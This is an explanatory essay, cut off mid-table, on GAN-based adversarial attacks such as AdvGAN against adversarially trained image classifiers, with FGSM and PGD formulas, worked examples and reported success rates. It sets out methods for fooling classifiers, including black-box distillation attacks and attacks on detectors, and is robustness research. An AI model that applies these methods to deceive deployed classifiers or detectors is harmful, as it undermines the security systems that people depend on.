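# How strong are GAN-based attacks on adversarially trained classifiers?

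## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and generative attackers

An adversarial example is an image with small, deliberately chosen changes that make a neural network misclassify it, even though a person sees the same picture as before. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have worked both on finding these examples with little computation and on building classifiers that resist them. The best-known defence is adversarial training, which means training the classifier on adversarial examples. Some researchers have used generative adversarial networks (GANs), a technique for producing realistic synthetic images, to produce adversarial examples in large numbers. They can also train such a generator against a classifier that has already gone through adversarial training.

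### From pixels to a wrong label

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, each image has 28 by 28 pixels, so the list holds 784 numbers between 0 and 1. The network multiplies these numbers by its weights, applies a simple non-linear function, and repeats this over several layers to produce one score for each of the ten digits. The softmax function then converts the scores into positive numbers that sum to 1, and the network predicts the digit with the largest number. To train the network, its developer picks a loss, a number that is large when the correct digit gets a low score, and computes its gradient, which is how much the loss would rise or fall if each weight moved slightly. The developer then shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats both steps many thousands of times.

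An attacker can apply the same calculation to the pixels. As the essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* explains, taking the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, with the weights fixed, shows which pixels to darken and which to lighten to increase the loss.

Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, give the usual formal definition. Let $x$ be a real input, $x'$ the altered one, $\hat{y}$ the predicted label and $d$ a measure of distance. Then $x'$ is an adversarial example if

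$$d(x', x) < \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad \hat{y}(x') \neq \hat{y}(x).$$

No program can check whether a person would still give the image its original label, so the perturbation limit $\epsilon$ stands in for that condition.

Most experiments on hardened classifiers measure distance with the $L_\infty$ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel. The attacker may alter every pixel, each by at most $\epsilon$. The usual limit on MNIST is 0.3. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, it is 8 on the 0-to-255 scale of pixel values, or about 0.03. The MNIST limit can be ten times larger because the digits are nearly pure black and white and stay legible under a good deal of grey. With a limit above 0.5, an attacker could turn every image the same uniform grey, and no classifier could tell them apart.

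Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a linear model to explain why such small changes matter. Suppose the score for a class is a weighted sum of $n$ pixels and the average size of a weight is $m$. An attacker who moves each pixel by $\epsilon$, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, changes the score by $\epsilon m n$. With 784 pixels and a limit of 0.3, the score can change by up to $235m$, compared with about $0.3m$ from changing a single pixel. The total effect grows with the number of pixels, even though the limit per pixel stays the same. Deep networks are not linear, but their designers choose components that behave almost linearly because these are easier to train, and Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this near-linearity is enough to make the networks vulnerable.

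### One step and many steps

Their argument led directly to an attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The attacker computes the gradient of the loss $L$ once, keeps only its sign at each pixel, and moves every pixel by the full limit:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $y$ for the true label. For a linear model with two classes this is the most damaging change possible within the limit. For a deep network it is a guess, because the gradient at the starting image may point the wrong way a short distance off.

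Projected gradient descent (PGD) makes many small moves and looks again after each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha \, \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, $S$ is the set of allowed perturbations, and $\Pi$ is a projection that moves any pixel outside the limit back to the nearest allowed value. The attacker usually starts from a random allowed perturbation and may restart several times, keeping the best result. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used 40 steps of 0.01 on MNIST and, in training on CIFAR-10, 7 steps of 2 on the 0-to-255 scale. PGD must run these steps separately for each image, which a trained generator avoids.

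Both attacks need the gradient, and therefore white-box access, which means access to the network's architecture and weights. An attacker with black-box access sees at most the classifier's outputs, and commonly builds the attack on a substitute model in the hope that it will transfer, or also work on the real classifier. White-box and black-box attacks can be either untargeted, where any wrong label will do, or targeted, where the attacker wants one particular wrong label.

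### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on real images. Mądry and colleagues replaced each image's loss with the worst loss an attacker could cause within the limit:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the perturbation $\delta$ that raises the loss most for each image. The defender then looks for weights that minimize the average loss under these perturbations, which is the outer minimization. In practice, the defender runs PGD on each image in a batch against the current weights, adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images, and repeats this with the next batch. The result is a hardened classifier.

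If the defender could solve the inner problem exactly and drive the resulting loss close to zero, no attack within the limit could succeed, including PGD and GAN-based attacks. Nobody can solve it exactly for networks of this kind, so robustness depends on how good the approximation is. FGSM approximates the solution poorly at large limits. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM examples overfitted to them and had no robustness against PGD.

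An older result suggests the same problem. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on an equal mix of clean and FGSM images of digits, and its error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. But its error rate was 19.6% on examples made for the original, undefended network. An attacker who can see the trained network should do at least as well as one who can't. The attack did slightly worse with that access, which suggests that the network's gradients no longer reliably showed where it was weak. Wiyatno and colleagues describe this effect, gradient masking, as a known consequence of training on FGSM.

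The evidence for PGD is better. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They therefore conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients of the loss with respect to the input will find perturbations with much higher loss than PGD does, and that a network robust to PGD is robust to all such attacks. A generator trained through the classifier's gradients is one of these attacks, so the conjecture covers it as long as its perturbations stay within the same limit.

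The conjecture assumes that the defender's PGD approximates the worst case. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026), a benchmark of programs that spot manipulated faces, shows how this assumption can fail. After adversarial training with PGD, one detector, SPSL, was fooled by only 0.14% of PGD attacks but by 42.7% of FGSM attacks. Under the same perturbation limit, a multi-step attack should be able to find whatever a single-step attack can, so a detector that had solved the inner problem would have resisted both. The paper's explanation is that the detectors learned the artifacts of one attack.

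### GANs and generative attackers

A GAN is a pair of neural networks that train against each other. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, compared them to counterfeiters and police. The generator $G$ turns random noise $z$ into synthetic data, such as an image. The discriminator $D$ receives real and synthetic images and outputs the probability that a given one is real. Training alternates between improving $D$ at this task and improving $G$ at defeating it, which amounts to the game

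$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_x[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_z[\log(1 - D(G(z)))].$$

In theory, if the networks are large enough and the discriminator reaches its optimum at every stage, the generator ends up reproducing the distribution of the real data and the discriminator outputs one half for every input.

A generative attacker adds a third network, the classifier under attack. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known design, AdvGAN, in which the generator takes a real image and outputs a perturbation for it. The generator is trained to make the perturbed image look real to the discriminator while causing the classifier to mislabel it. Xiao and colleagues called this attack semi-white-box because the attacker needs the classifier's internals to train the generator, but can then perturb any new image in one pass without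 using the classifier again. Other generators create whole images from scratch without a perturbation limit, and these images are called unrestricted adversarial examples.

"Adversarial training" can mean the defence described above or the training of a GAN's generator and discriminator against each other, and Wiyatno and colleagues warn against confusing the two. From here on, the term means only the defence. A GAN's discriminator changes along with the generator during training, but the classifier in AdvGAN's white-box attack stays fixed.

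### Three experiments under one name

A statement such as "the GAN attack achieves a given success rate against adversarial training" can describe three quite different experiments.

(a) With a fixed attacker, the researcher trains a generator on an ordinary classifier, then hardens the classifier and tests the old generator on it. Xiao and colleagues did this in their main comparison of defences. They assumed that the attacker did not know of any defence, so they made all the adversarial examples on the original models and then tested them on hardened versions. They called this a "weaker threat model". It tests whether attacks transfer from one set of weights to another. A high success rate is impressive because the attacker did not know about the defence, but a low one is weak evidence that the hardened classifier is robust, because the generator was never trained to exploit its remaining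 weaknesses.

(b) With a retrained attacker, the researcher hardens the classifier first and then trains a generator on it, with access to its gradients. The same paper includes such a white-box attack on a hardened MNIST network that Mądry's group had published. Its results on defences therefore aren't a single finding, because they cover both an attacker that had never seen the hardened network and one that had trained on it.

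(c) In alternating retraining, the generator trains on the current classifier, the classifier trains on the generator's latest output, and the cycle repeats. Wiyatno and colleagues listed this kind of min-max game as a promising research direction. They hoped it might give some guarantee of robustness, provided the classifier did not forget earlier attacks as it learned to resist new ones. Success rates need careful interpretation because they depend on which side trained last.

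The question of how strong GAN-based attacks are against hardened classifiers concerns (b) and (c). Experiments with a fixed attacker are much easier to run, but they only test whether old attacks still work after the defender has adapted.

### Two ways of keeping score

Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs that the classifier gets wrong or, in a targeted attack, assigns to the class the attacker chose. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right. For untargeted attacks on the same set of images, the two add up to 100%. For targeted attacks they may not, because the classifier can assign an image to a wrong class other than the one the attacker chose.

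AdvGAN's most quoted number, 92.76%, is the accuracy a hardened network kept under attack, but it can easily be mistaken for the attack's success rate. *MNIST Challenge* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) invited anyone to attack the network, whose weights were kept secret. Entrants submitted altered versions of all 10,000 MNIST test images, with no pixel changed by more than 0.3, and the organisers ranked the entries by the network's remaining accuracy. AdvGAN came first among the black-box entries. The network still read 9,276 of the digits correctly, so the attack succeeded on at most 7.24% of them. The number is easy to misread because the abstract by Xiao and colleagues says AdvGAN placed first "with 92.76% accuracy" one sentence after mentioning a "high attack success rate".

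"At most" is needed because some of those errors would occur without an attack. The MNIST network in Mądry and colleagues' paper, built by the same method, scored 98.8% on unaltered images, so a similar network would misread about 120 of 10,000 digits anyway. That leaves roughly 600 errors caused by the generator.

Robust accuracy also depends on the attack used to measure it. In that paper, the same network scored 93.2% against PGD with 40 steps and one start, and 89.3% against PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts. Any such figure is therefore an upper limit on the classifier's accuracy against the strongest possible attacker. A generator that does badly against a hardened classifier may simply be a weak attacker.

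Researchers disagree about how well a generator can attack an adversarially trained classifier once it trains on that classifier. Some argue that adversarial training removes most of the errors any gradient-based attacker could find within the perturbation limit, so the generator's success rate drops and stays low however often the attacker retrains it. Others argue that adversarial training mainly defeats the attacks the defender trained on, so a generator retrained on the hardened classifier finds new errors and regains much of its strength.

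## How a generative attacker is trained against a fixed classifier

In AdvGAN, the generator $G$ takes a real image $x$ and outputs a perturbation $G(x)$, a positive or negative change for each pixel. The discriminator $D$ and the classifier $f$ both take the candidate adversarial example, $x + G(x)$, as input.

The attacker trains $G$ and $D$ while keeping the weights of $f$ frozen. Gradients still pass through $f$, because the attacker needs to know how each pixel of the candidate affects the classifier's scores. PGD uses this information to alter a single image, whereas AdvGAN uses it to update the generator's weights, so training on one image also changes the perturbations $G$ produces for all the others.

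### The objective

Xiao and colleagues concentrated on targeted attacks. With $t$ as the target class, their full objective is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \alpha \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}} + \beta \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{hinge}},$$

where the attacker chooses the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Training adjusts the generator to lower $\mathcal{L}$ and the discriminator to raise it.

The attack loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ measures how far the classifier is from choosing the target class. It could be the loss that originally trained the classifier, but in their experiments Xiao and colleagues took a margin loss from an earlier attack by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner. Writing $x'$ for $x + G(x)$, the loss for one image is

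$$\max\left(\max_{i \neq t} f(x')_i - f(x')_t, \; 0\right).$$

This is the lead of the highest-scoring other class over the target. Once the target class has the highest score, the loss is zero.

The GAN loss has the same form as in an ordinary GAN, except that the generator starts from a real image instead of random noise:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\log D(x) + \log(1 - D(x'))\big].$$

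The discriminator's real examples come from the image's original class, so an altered 3 has to pass for a real 3. In practice, Xiao and colleagues replaced the logarithms with squared errors, a common change that makes GAN training more stable.

The hinge loss penalises large perturbations:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{hinge}} = \mathbb{E}_x \max(0, \|G(x)\|_2 - c).$$

Here $\|G(x)\|_2$ is the $L_2$ norm, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and $c$ is a bound the attacker sets. Perturbations with a norm below $c$ incur no penalty.

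The hinge loss alone can't enforce the perturbation limit. It is a soft penalty that the other two losses can outweigh, and it measures the $L_2$ norm, while the experiments used the usual $L_\infty$ limits. Changing a single pixel by 0.9 gives an $L_2$ norm of only 0.9 but is three times the MNIST limit. An attacker who must respect a limit therefore has to clip or rescale the generator's output. *Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues, 2017) multiplies the output by $\min(1, \epsilon / \|G(x)\|)$, which shrinks any perturbation that is too large. *GENADA* (Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues, 2026), a generative attack on time-series classifiers, uses $\epsilon \tanh(G(x))$, which can't change any value by more than $\epsilon$ because $\tanh$ lies between −1 and 1.

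### One training step

Suppose the image is a 3, the target is 8, and the attacker has set $c = 3$, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$. All the numbers here are invented. The classifier gives the current candidate a score of 6.0 for 3, 4.5 for 8, 2.0 for 5 and lower scores for every other digit.

The highest-scoring digit other than 8 is 3, so the attack loss is $6.0 - 4.5 = 1.5$. Its gradient is +1 with respect to the score for 3, −1 with respect to the score for 8, and zero for the rest. The update therefore trains the generator to produce perturbations that lower the score for 3 and raise the score for 8. The score for 5 has no effect unless it exceeds the score for 3.

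The perturbation has an $L_2$ norm of 4.2, compared with 8.4 if all 784 pixels moved by the full 0.3. The norm exceeds $c$ by 1.2, so the hinge loss is 1.2 and adds 0.6 to the objective after weighting. The hinge loss pushes the generator to shrink all the pixel changes in proportion, including those that help the attack.

The discriminator gives the candidate a probability of 0.2 of being real, so the generator's share of the GAN loss is $\log(1 - 0.2) = -0.22$. This would fall to −0.69 if the probability rose to 0.5, so minimising it pushes the generator towards changes that look like part of a handwritten 3. The generator's total loss for the image is $1.5 - 0.22 + 0.6 = 1.88$. In real training, the attacker averages this loss over a batch of 128 images, and an update that lowers it for one image may raise it for another.

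Some steps later, the scores might be 4.9 for 3 and 5.1 for 8, with a norm of 3.6. The attack loss and its gradient are now zero, but the hinge loss is still 0.6 and continues to shrink the perturbation. If 8 loses its lead, the attack loss becomes positive again and training raises 8's score relative to 3's. Successful examples therefore tend to end up just past the point where the two classes tie, and a modest change to the classifier's weights may undo them. This is one reason to expect a fixed attacker to do badly once the defender has hardened the classifier. To allow for a larger lead, Hayes and Danezis (2017), in *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models*, included a confidence threshold $\kappa$ in their margin loss, so that the loss keeps falling until the wrong class leads by $\kappa$, but they too set $\kappa$ to zero in all their experiments.

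### Does the discriminator help the attack?

Xiao and colleagues tested the loss terms by removing or replacing them. On an undefended MNIST classifier, with a perturbation limit of 0.3, the attack trained with the full objective succeeded on 98.3% of images. Without the GAN loss, the success rate was 91.1%. When they also replaced the hinge loss with a plain penalty on the $L_2$ norm, it was 86.2%.

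The last drop makes sense because a plain penalty pulls every perturbation towards zero, even when it is well within the limit. The benefit of the GAN loss is more surprising, since an extra demand on the generator should reduce its success if it has any effect. Perhaps the GAN loss steadies training, but the experiment doesn't show that. Poursaeed and colleagues, by contrast, found that adding a discriminator's loss to their own generator "led to sub-optimal results", so they left it out. Baronov and colleagues also trained without a discriminator, and suggested one only as a way to make future attacks harder to notice.

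The discriminator's original purpose was to make altered images look real, and Xiao and colleagues tested this separately. They perturbed 100 photographs by at most 0.01 per pixel, and every one fooled Inception-v3, a classifier for ImageNet (a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes). They showed people each original beside its altered version for two seconds and asked which looked more realistic. People chose the altered image in 49.4% of 500 answers, about what guessing would give. The study did not include perturbations made without a discriminator, which might have looked just as realistic with such a small limit.

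### Adversarial Transformation Networks

The version with a plain size penalty imitates the design that started this line of work. In *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, Baluja and Fischer (2017) trained a network, without a discriminator, to turn images into adversarial examples for a frozen classifier. Their objective combined a penalty on the distance between the original and altered images, weighted by $\beta$, with a loss that pushed the classifier's output toward a new set of probabilities. To get these, they took the classifier's probabilities for the original image, raised the target class's to 1.5 times the largest one, and rescaled them all to sum to 1. If the classifier originally ranked a digit as 3, then 8, then 5, a generator targeting 7 should produce the ranking 7, 3, 8, 5. They kept the rest of the order intact to discourage unnecessary changes to the image.

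They trained a separate generator for each target digit and tried three generator architectures. With the weight $\beta$ at 0.01, the average success rate was between 62% and 69%, depending on the architecture. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.001 raised the rate to between 89% and 96% but made the digits visibly less faithful to the originals. That increase of about 25 points or more is twice the gap between the best and worst objectives in AdvGAN's ablation. Xiao and colleagues wrote their reduced objectives without adjustable weights, so some of the gap in the ablation may reflect tuning.

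AdvGAN added the discriminator and the hinge loss. Another attack from 2017, MalGAN, had already used a GAN to hide malware from detection programs.

### Speed

Once trained, AdvGAN produced 1,000 adversarial examples in under 0.01 seconds. FGSM took 0.06 seconds, because it has to run the classifier forwards and backwards for every image, and a Carlini-Wagner-style optimisation attack took more than three hours. The comparison excludes the time needed to train the generator and omits PGD, the attack that matters most for hardened classifiers. Forty steps of PGD take about as long as forty runs of FGSM, or 2.4 seconds on these figures. The generator would still be hundreds of times faster, but 2.4 seconds is short enough for someone testing a classifier.

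Speed matters more to a defender than to an attacker, because adversarial training needs new adversarial examples at every step. Xiao and colleagues suggested AdvGAN for this purpose. But the classifier also changes at every step, and a generator trained against earlier weights does not adapt unless it is updated, which takes much of the computation it was meant to save.

The generator may also trade some strength for speed. Baronov and colleagues compared their single-pass generator with ten steps of iterated FGSM, a close relative of PGD, on nine pairings of a dataset with an unhardened classifier. The generator changed more of the classifier's predictions in three pairings and fewer in six, even though they reported the best of several generator architectures each time. In one pairing, it changed 46% of predictions, while iterated FGSM changed 89%.

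### Attacking a classifier without its gradients

A black-box attacker has no gradients to train a generator with. Xiao and colleagues solved this by distillation, which means training a local network to reproduce another network's outputs. If $b$ is the black-box classifier and $f$ the local copy, static distillation minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_x \, \mathcal{H}(f(x), b(x)),$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is the cross-entropy, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities disagree. The attacker uses images that were not in the black box's training data, freezes the finished copy, and trains AdvGAN on it as before.

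This method trains the copy to match the black box only on clean images, so the generator may produce many images that the copy misclassifies but the black box classifies correctly. Dynamic distillation addresses this by alternating between two updates. The attacker trains the generator and discriminator for a while against the current copy, then sends the perturbed images to the black box and trains the copy to match its outputs on both clean and perturbed images. If the generator has been exploiting an error that only the copy makes, training on the new outputs corrects that error.

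The success rates were very different:

| Black-box classifier | Static distillation | Dynamic distillation |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, model A | 30.7% | 93.4% |
| MNIST, model B | 66.6% | 90.1% |
| MNIST, model C | 87.3% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 10.3% | 78.5% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 13.3% | 81.8% |

On MNIST the local copy had the same architecture as model C, which probably explains why static distillation worked so well there. Elsewhere the attack had to transfer between networks with different architectures, and generators of this type transfer poorly. Baluja and Fischer trained a generator that succeeded 82.5% of the time against its own MNIST classifier, but 15.7% of the time against a second network with the same architecture and different starting weights.

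Dynamic distillation leaves the classifier under attack unchanged, although it resembles the alternating retraining of attacker and classifier. The attacker trains a copy of the classifier on the generator's output so that the copy matches the original more closely, including its mistakes. This requires a steady supply of queries, which the owner of the black box may notice or refuse.

Attackers still use the static version when queries are scarce. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Neural Biomarker Identification Systems* (2026) describes an attack on software that identifies people from recordings of their brain activity. The attacker trains a small model to approximate the system's similarity score, freezes it, and then trains a generator with an attack loss, a size penalty and a discriminator, much as in AdvGAN. Baronov and colleagues distilled the attack instead of the classifier. They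 ran iterated FGSM once over the training data, saved the perturbations, and trained a generator to reproduce them, after which they no longer needed the classifier's gradients.

### One perturbation per image, one for all, or a whole new image

AdvGAN computes a separate perturbation for each image. Other generators produce a universal perturbation, a single pattern that causes errors when added to almost any image. The generator of Hayes and Danezis turns 100 random numbers into such a pattern without taking the image as input, and it is trained to make the pattern fool the classifier on as many images as possible. With perturbations limited to 10 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, it caused error rates of 67% to 85% on three undefended CIFAR-10 classifiers. It also needed little data. Patterns learned from 50 images fooled one of these classifiers on 17.1% of new images, and patterns learned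 from a fifth of the training set fooled it on 80.2%. The random input lets one generator produce many different patterns. *Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks* (2020) describes a similar generator, NAG, whose loss explicitly rewards variety.

A universal perturbation is harder to find than one tailored to each image, since the same pattern must work on every image. Poursaeed and colleagues trained generators for both types with a perturbation limit of 10. Against Inception-v3, image-specific perturbations changed 98.3% of predictions and a universal one changed 82.7%. The gap was wider for targeted attacks, at 89.1% and 52.0%. On VGG-16, another ImageNet classifier, the universal perturbation did slightly better, with 83.7% against 80.8%. A generator that takes the image as input could output the universal pattern for every image, so it should never do worse. Its lower score suggests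 that training did not find the best attack available to it, which may also be the reason when a generator fails against a hardened classifier.

A generator that receives each image as input can still learn to make nearly the same change to all of them. One of Baluja and Fischer's generators, trained to make an ImageNet classifier label images as soccer balls, added nearly the same faint ball to each one.

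Baluja and Fischer also built a generator that redraws the whole image, with a penalty for differing from the original. On ImageNet, it fooled the classifier more often than their perturbation generators did, but it blurred edges and fine detail. Other generators create images that don't have to resemble an original. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) distinguishes GANs that generate images within a norm limit from those that generate unrestricted adversarial examples, which PGD-based adversarial training was not designed to stop.

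### When the frozen classifier is a hardened one

To attack a hardened classifier, the attacker follows the same procedure with the hardened weights in place of the ordinary ones. By the chain rule, the attack loss changes the generator's weights $\theta_G$ according to

$$\nabla_{\theta_G} \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\left(\frac{\partial G(x)}{\partial \theta_G}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_{x'} \, \ell_f(x', t)\right],$$

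where $\ell_f$ is the attack loss for one image. The classifier affects the generator only through the last factor, the gradient with respect to the pixels, and adversarial training changes this gradient considerably.

The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is much smaller in a hardened classifier. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) reports the sum of the gradient's absolute values over all pixels for several ImageNet classifiers. The average sum was 3,013 for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 57 for a hardened one. For Swin-B, a newer type of network, it was 3,892 and 37. To a first approximation, the most an attacker can raise the loss within an $L_\infty$ limit is $\epsilon$ times this sum, so a small perturbation can raise it 50 to 100 times less on the hardened networks. These figures are for the ordinary training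 loss on clean images, and the gradient of AdvGAN's margin loss need not shrink by the same factor. But if it shrinks at all, the GAN and hinge losses have relatively more influence on training, and an attacker who keeps the old values of their weights, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, will train a generator that makes inconspicuous but ineffective perturbations. A fair test of a retrained attacker therefore has to retune these weights.

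Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, warned that small gradients may be only gradient masking. But the hardened ImageNet classifiers pass a stricter test. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attacked them with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, some of which need no gradients, with pixel changes limited to 4 on the 0-to-255 scale. The hardened ResNet-50 kept 35% accuracy and the hardened Swin-B 56%, while the ordinary versions fell to zero.

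Adversarial training also changes the pattern of a classifier's gradients. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found that an ordinary network's gradients look like noise to a person, while those of an adversarially trained network follow edges and other visible features. When they ran PGD on adversarially trained networks with perturbation limits far larger than those used in training, it often produced images that looked like real members of another class. Such gradients push a generator to draw parts of the target digit or object, which is hard to do within a small perturbation limit.

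In one respect a hardened classifier is easier to attack, because its gradient changes less from one point to the next. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured this on a CIFAR-10 network before and after fine-tuning it on adversarial examples, with a limit of 4. Before fine-tuning, its accuracy was 38.0% under FGSM and 0.2% under 20 steps of PGD, so a single step missed many errors that repeated steps found. Afterwards, the figures were 61.0% and 56.9%. A generator also has to produce its perturbation in one pass. This should be only a small disadvantage against a hardened classifier, but there are far fewer errors within the limit for the generator to find.

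## The case that adversarial training weakens the generator

A generator can only exploit errors the classifier makes. If adversarial training has removed most of those within the perturbation limit, retraining the generator on the hardened classifier can't help much.

### From PGD to every gradient-based attack

The argument begins with a conjecture by Mądry and colleagues that a network robust to PGD is robust to every attack that relies only on gradients. They based it on their finding that PGD runs started at many random points around one image ended with nearly the same loss, even though the end points were about as far apart as random points in the allowed region. These losses were all far lower on an adversarially trained network than on an ordinary one.

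The similar losses matter because a generator produces perturbations by a different method from PGD. A different method might find a perturbation that PGD misses if an image had a few rare ones with much higher loss than the rest, but it gains nothing if nearly all the strong perturbations have about the same loss. Mądry and colleagues conceded that isolated perturbations with much higher loss might exist, but thought gradient methods would struggle to find them. They compared their guarantee to those in cryptography, which hold only against attackers with limited computing power.

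Their own tests were consistent with the conjecture. After 40 steps, an attack using Carlini and Wagner's margin loss, which AdvGAN also uses, left their hardened MNIST network with 94.0% accuracy, compared with 93.2% for PGD on the ordinary loss. On CIFAR-10, the strongest runs left 46.8% accuracy with the margin loss and 45.8% with the ordinary loss. Attacks made without access to the hardened weights were much weaker. When the researchers ran PGD on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and tested the resulting images on a hardened network of the same design, the hardened network classified 86.0% correctly, compared with 87.3% of clean images. None of these attacks used a generator, so the claim about generators was an extrapolation.

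### A ceiling on the generator's success

One part of the argument needs no conjecture. Suppose a generator $G$ never changes a pixel by more than $\epsilon$. Its output for an image $x$ is then one of the perturbations that an attacker working on that image alone could have chosen. If $G$ fools the classifier $f$ on $x$, at least one allowed perturbation fools it:

$$\mathbf{1}[f(x+G(x)) \neq y] \;\le\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathbf{1}[f(x+\delta) \neq y].$$

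Here $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Averaging both sides over a set of images shows that the generator's error rate can't exceed that of the best possible per-image attack. The inequality holds for every generator, whatever its architecture and however often the attacker retrains it.

The same reasoning applies to the loss. Wang and Yu (2019), in *A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks*, defined two risks for a classifier. To measure one, the attacker picks a separate perturbation for each image. To measure the other, the attacker picks a single set of generator weights $\phi$ for all the images. Since the generator's outputs are all allowed perturbations,

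$$\max_\phi \sum_i \ell\big(f(x_i + \epsilon G_\phi(x_i)), y_i\big) \;\le\; \sum_i \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell\big(f(x_i+\delta), y_i\big).$$

The best possible attack, which may be stronger than PGD, sets the ceiling on a generator's success. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (2018) treats any procedure that turns images into allowed perturbations, including PGD, as a search for a lower bound on the worst-case risk. Suppose 1,200 of 10,000 digits have some allowed perturbation that fools the classifier. A short run of PGD might find such perturbations for 700 of them and a good generator for 1,100, but no generator can exceed 1,200. The conjecture of Mądry and colleagues connects this ceiling to PGD: if a thorough PGD attack comes close to the ceiling, a generator can't do much better than that attack.

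How much this limits a generator depends on the dataset. On MNIST, the strongest PGD attack in Mądry and colleagues' paper reduced accuracy to 89.3%. If the conjecture is right, a generator can't push the error rate much above 11%. On CIFAR-10, the strongest PGD attack reduced accuracy to 45.8%, so a generator could in principle cause errors on more than half of the images. This limit therefore can't explain why a generator would cause few errors on CIFAR-10.

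### A linear example

A linear approximation suggests why a generator might struggle even when some errors remain. Let the margin $m(x)$ be the score of the correct class minus the highest other score, so that the classifier makes an error when the margin falls below zero. If the margin changes linearly near the image, with gradient $g$, then

$$m(x+\delta) = m(x) + g \cdot \delta \;\ge\; m(x) - \epsilon \|g\|_1,$$

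where $\|g\|_1$ is the $L_1$ norm, the sum of the gradient's absolute values. An FGSM step against the margin reaches this minimum. With invented numbers for one image and two classifiers:

| | Undefended | Hardened |
|---|---|---|
| Margin on the clean image | 6 | 4 |
| $L_1$ norm of the gradient | 40 | 8 |
| Largest possible fall at $\epsilon = 0.3$ | 12 | 2.4 |
| Lowest possible margin | −6 | 1.6 |
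| Limit at which the margin reaches zero | 0.15 | 0.5 |

The adversarially trained classifier has the smaller margin before perturbation, but it still labels the image correctly under every allowed perturbation because its scores change less when each pixel changes.

The generator also has a lot of room for error against the undefended classifier. Suppose it moves every pixel by 0.3 but sometimes in the wrong direction, and let $p$ be the share of the gradient's $L_1$ norm on the pixels it moves correctly. The margin then falls by $12(2p-1)$, which exceeds 6 whenever the generator gets less than a quarter of the gradient wrong ($p > 0.75$). This helps explain how one set of weights can fool an ordinary classifier on thousands of images, and how even a single universal pattern can work.

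A different image that the hardened classifier gets wrong under the best attack might have a margin of 2 and the same gradient norm of 8. The largest possible fall is still 2.4, so the generator needs $2.4(2p-1) > 2$, or $p$ above about 0.92. PGD can manage this because it computes the gradient for that image. A generator has to predict the signs from the image in one pass, with almost no room for error. On this account, adversarial training leaves fewer vulnerable images and makes the remaining ones harder to attack with a generator than with PGD.

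The generator's training loss can also be misleading. Against the first hardened image, training can lower the margin from 4 to 1.6, which looks like steady progress, without ever producing an error.

However, adversarial training may also help the generator. Tsipras and colleagues saw that the gradients of adversarially trained networks follow edges, which may make them easier to predict than the noise-like gradients of an ordinary network. The linear example can't show which effect is larger, so experiments are needed.

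### AdvGAN against defences it had not seen

The most extensive results for AdvGAN on defended classifiers come from fixed attackers. Xiao and colleagues trained generators on three MNIST networks and two CIFAR-10 networks, then tested them on versions of each network hardened in three ways. The first used FGSM examples, the second (ensemble adversarial training) added FGSM examples made on other, ordinary networks, and the third was the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues. The optimisation attack in the table is a slow one in the style of Carlini and Wagner, and all figures are success rates.

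| Network | Hardened with | FGSM | Optimisation | AdvGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, A | FGSM | 4.3% | 4.6% | 8.0% |
| | Ensemble | 1.6% | 4.2% | 6.3% |
| | PGD | 4.4% | 3.0% | 5.6% |
| MNIST, B | FGSM | 6.0% | 4.5% | 7.2% |
| | Ensemble | 2.7% | 3.2% | 5.8% |
| | PGD | 9.0% | 3.0% | 6.6% |
| MNIST, C | FGSM | 2.7% | 3.0% | 18.7% |
| | Ensemble | 1.6% | 2.2% | 13.5% |
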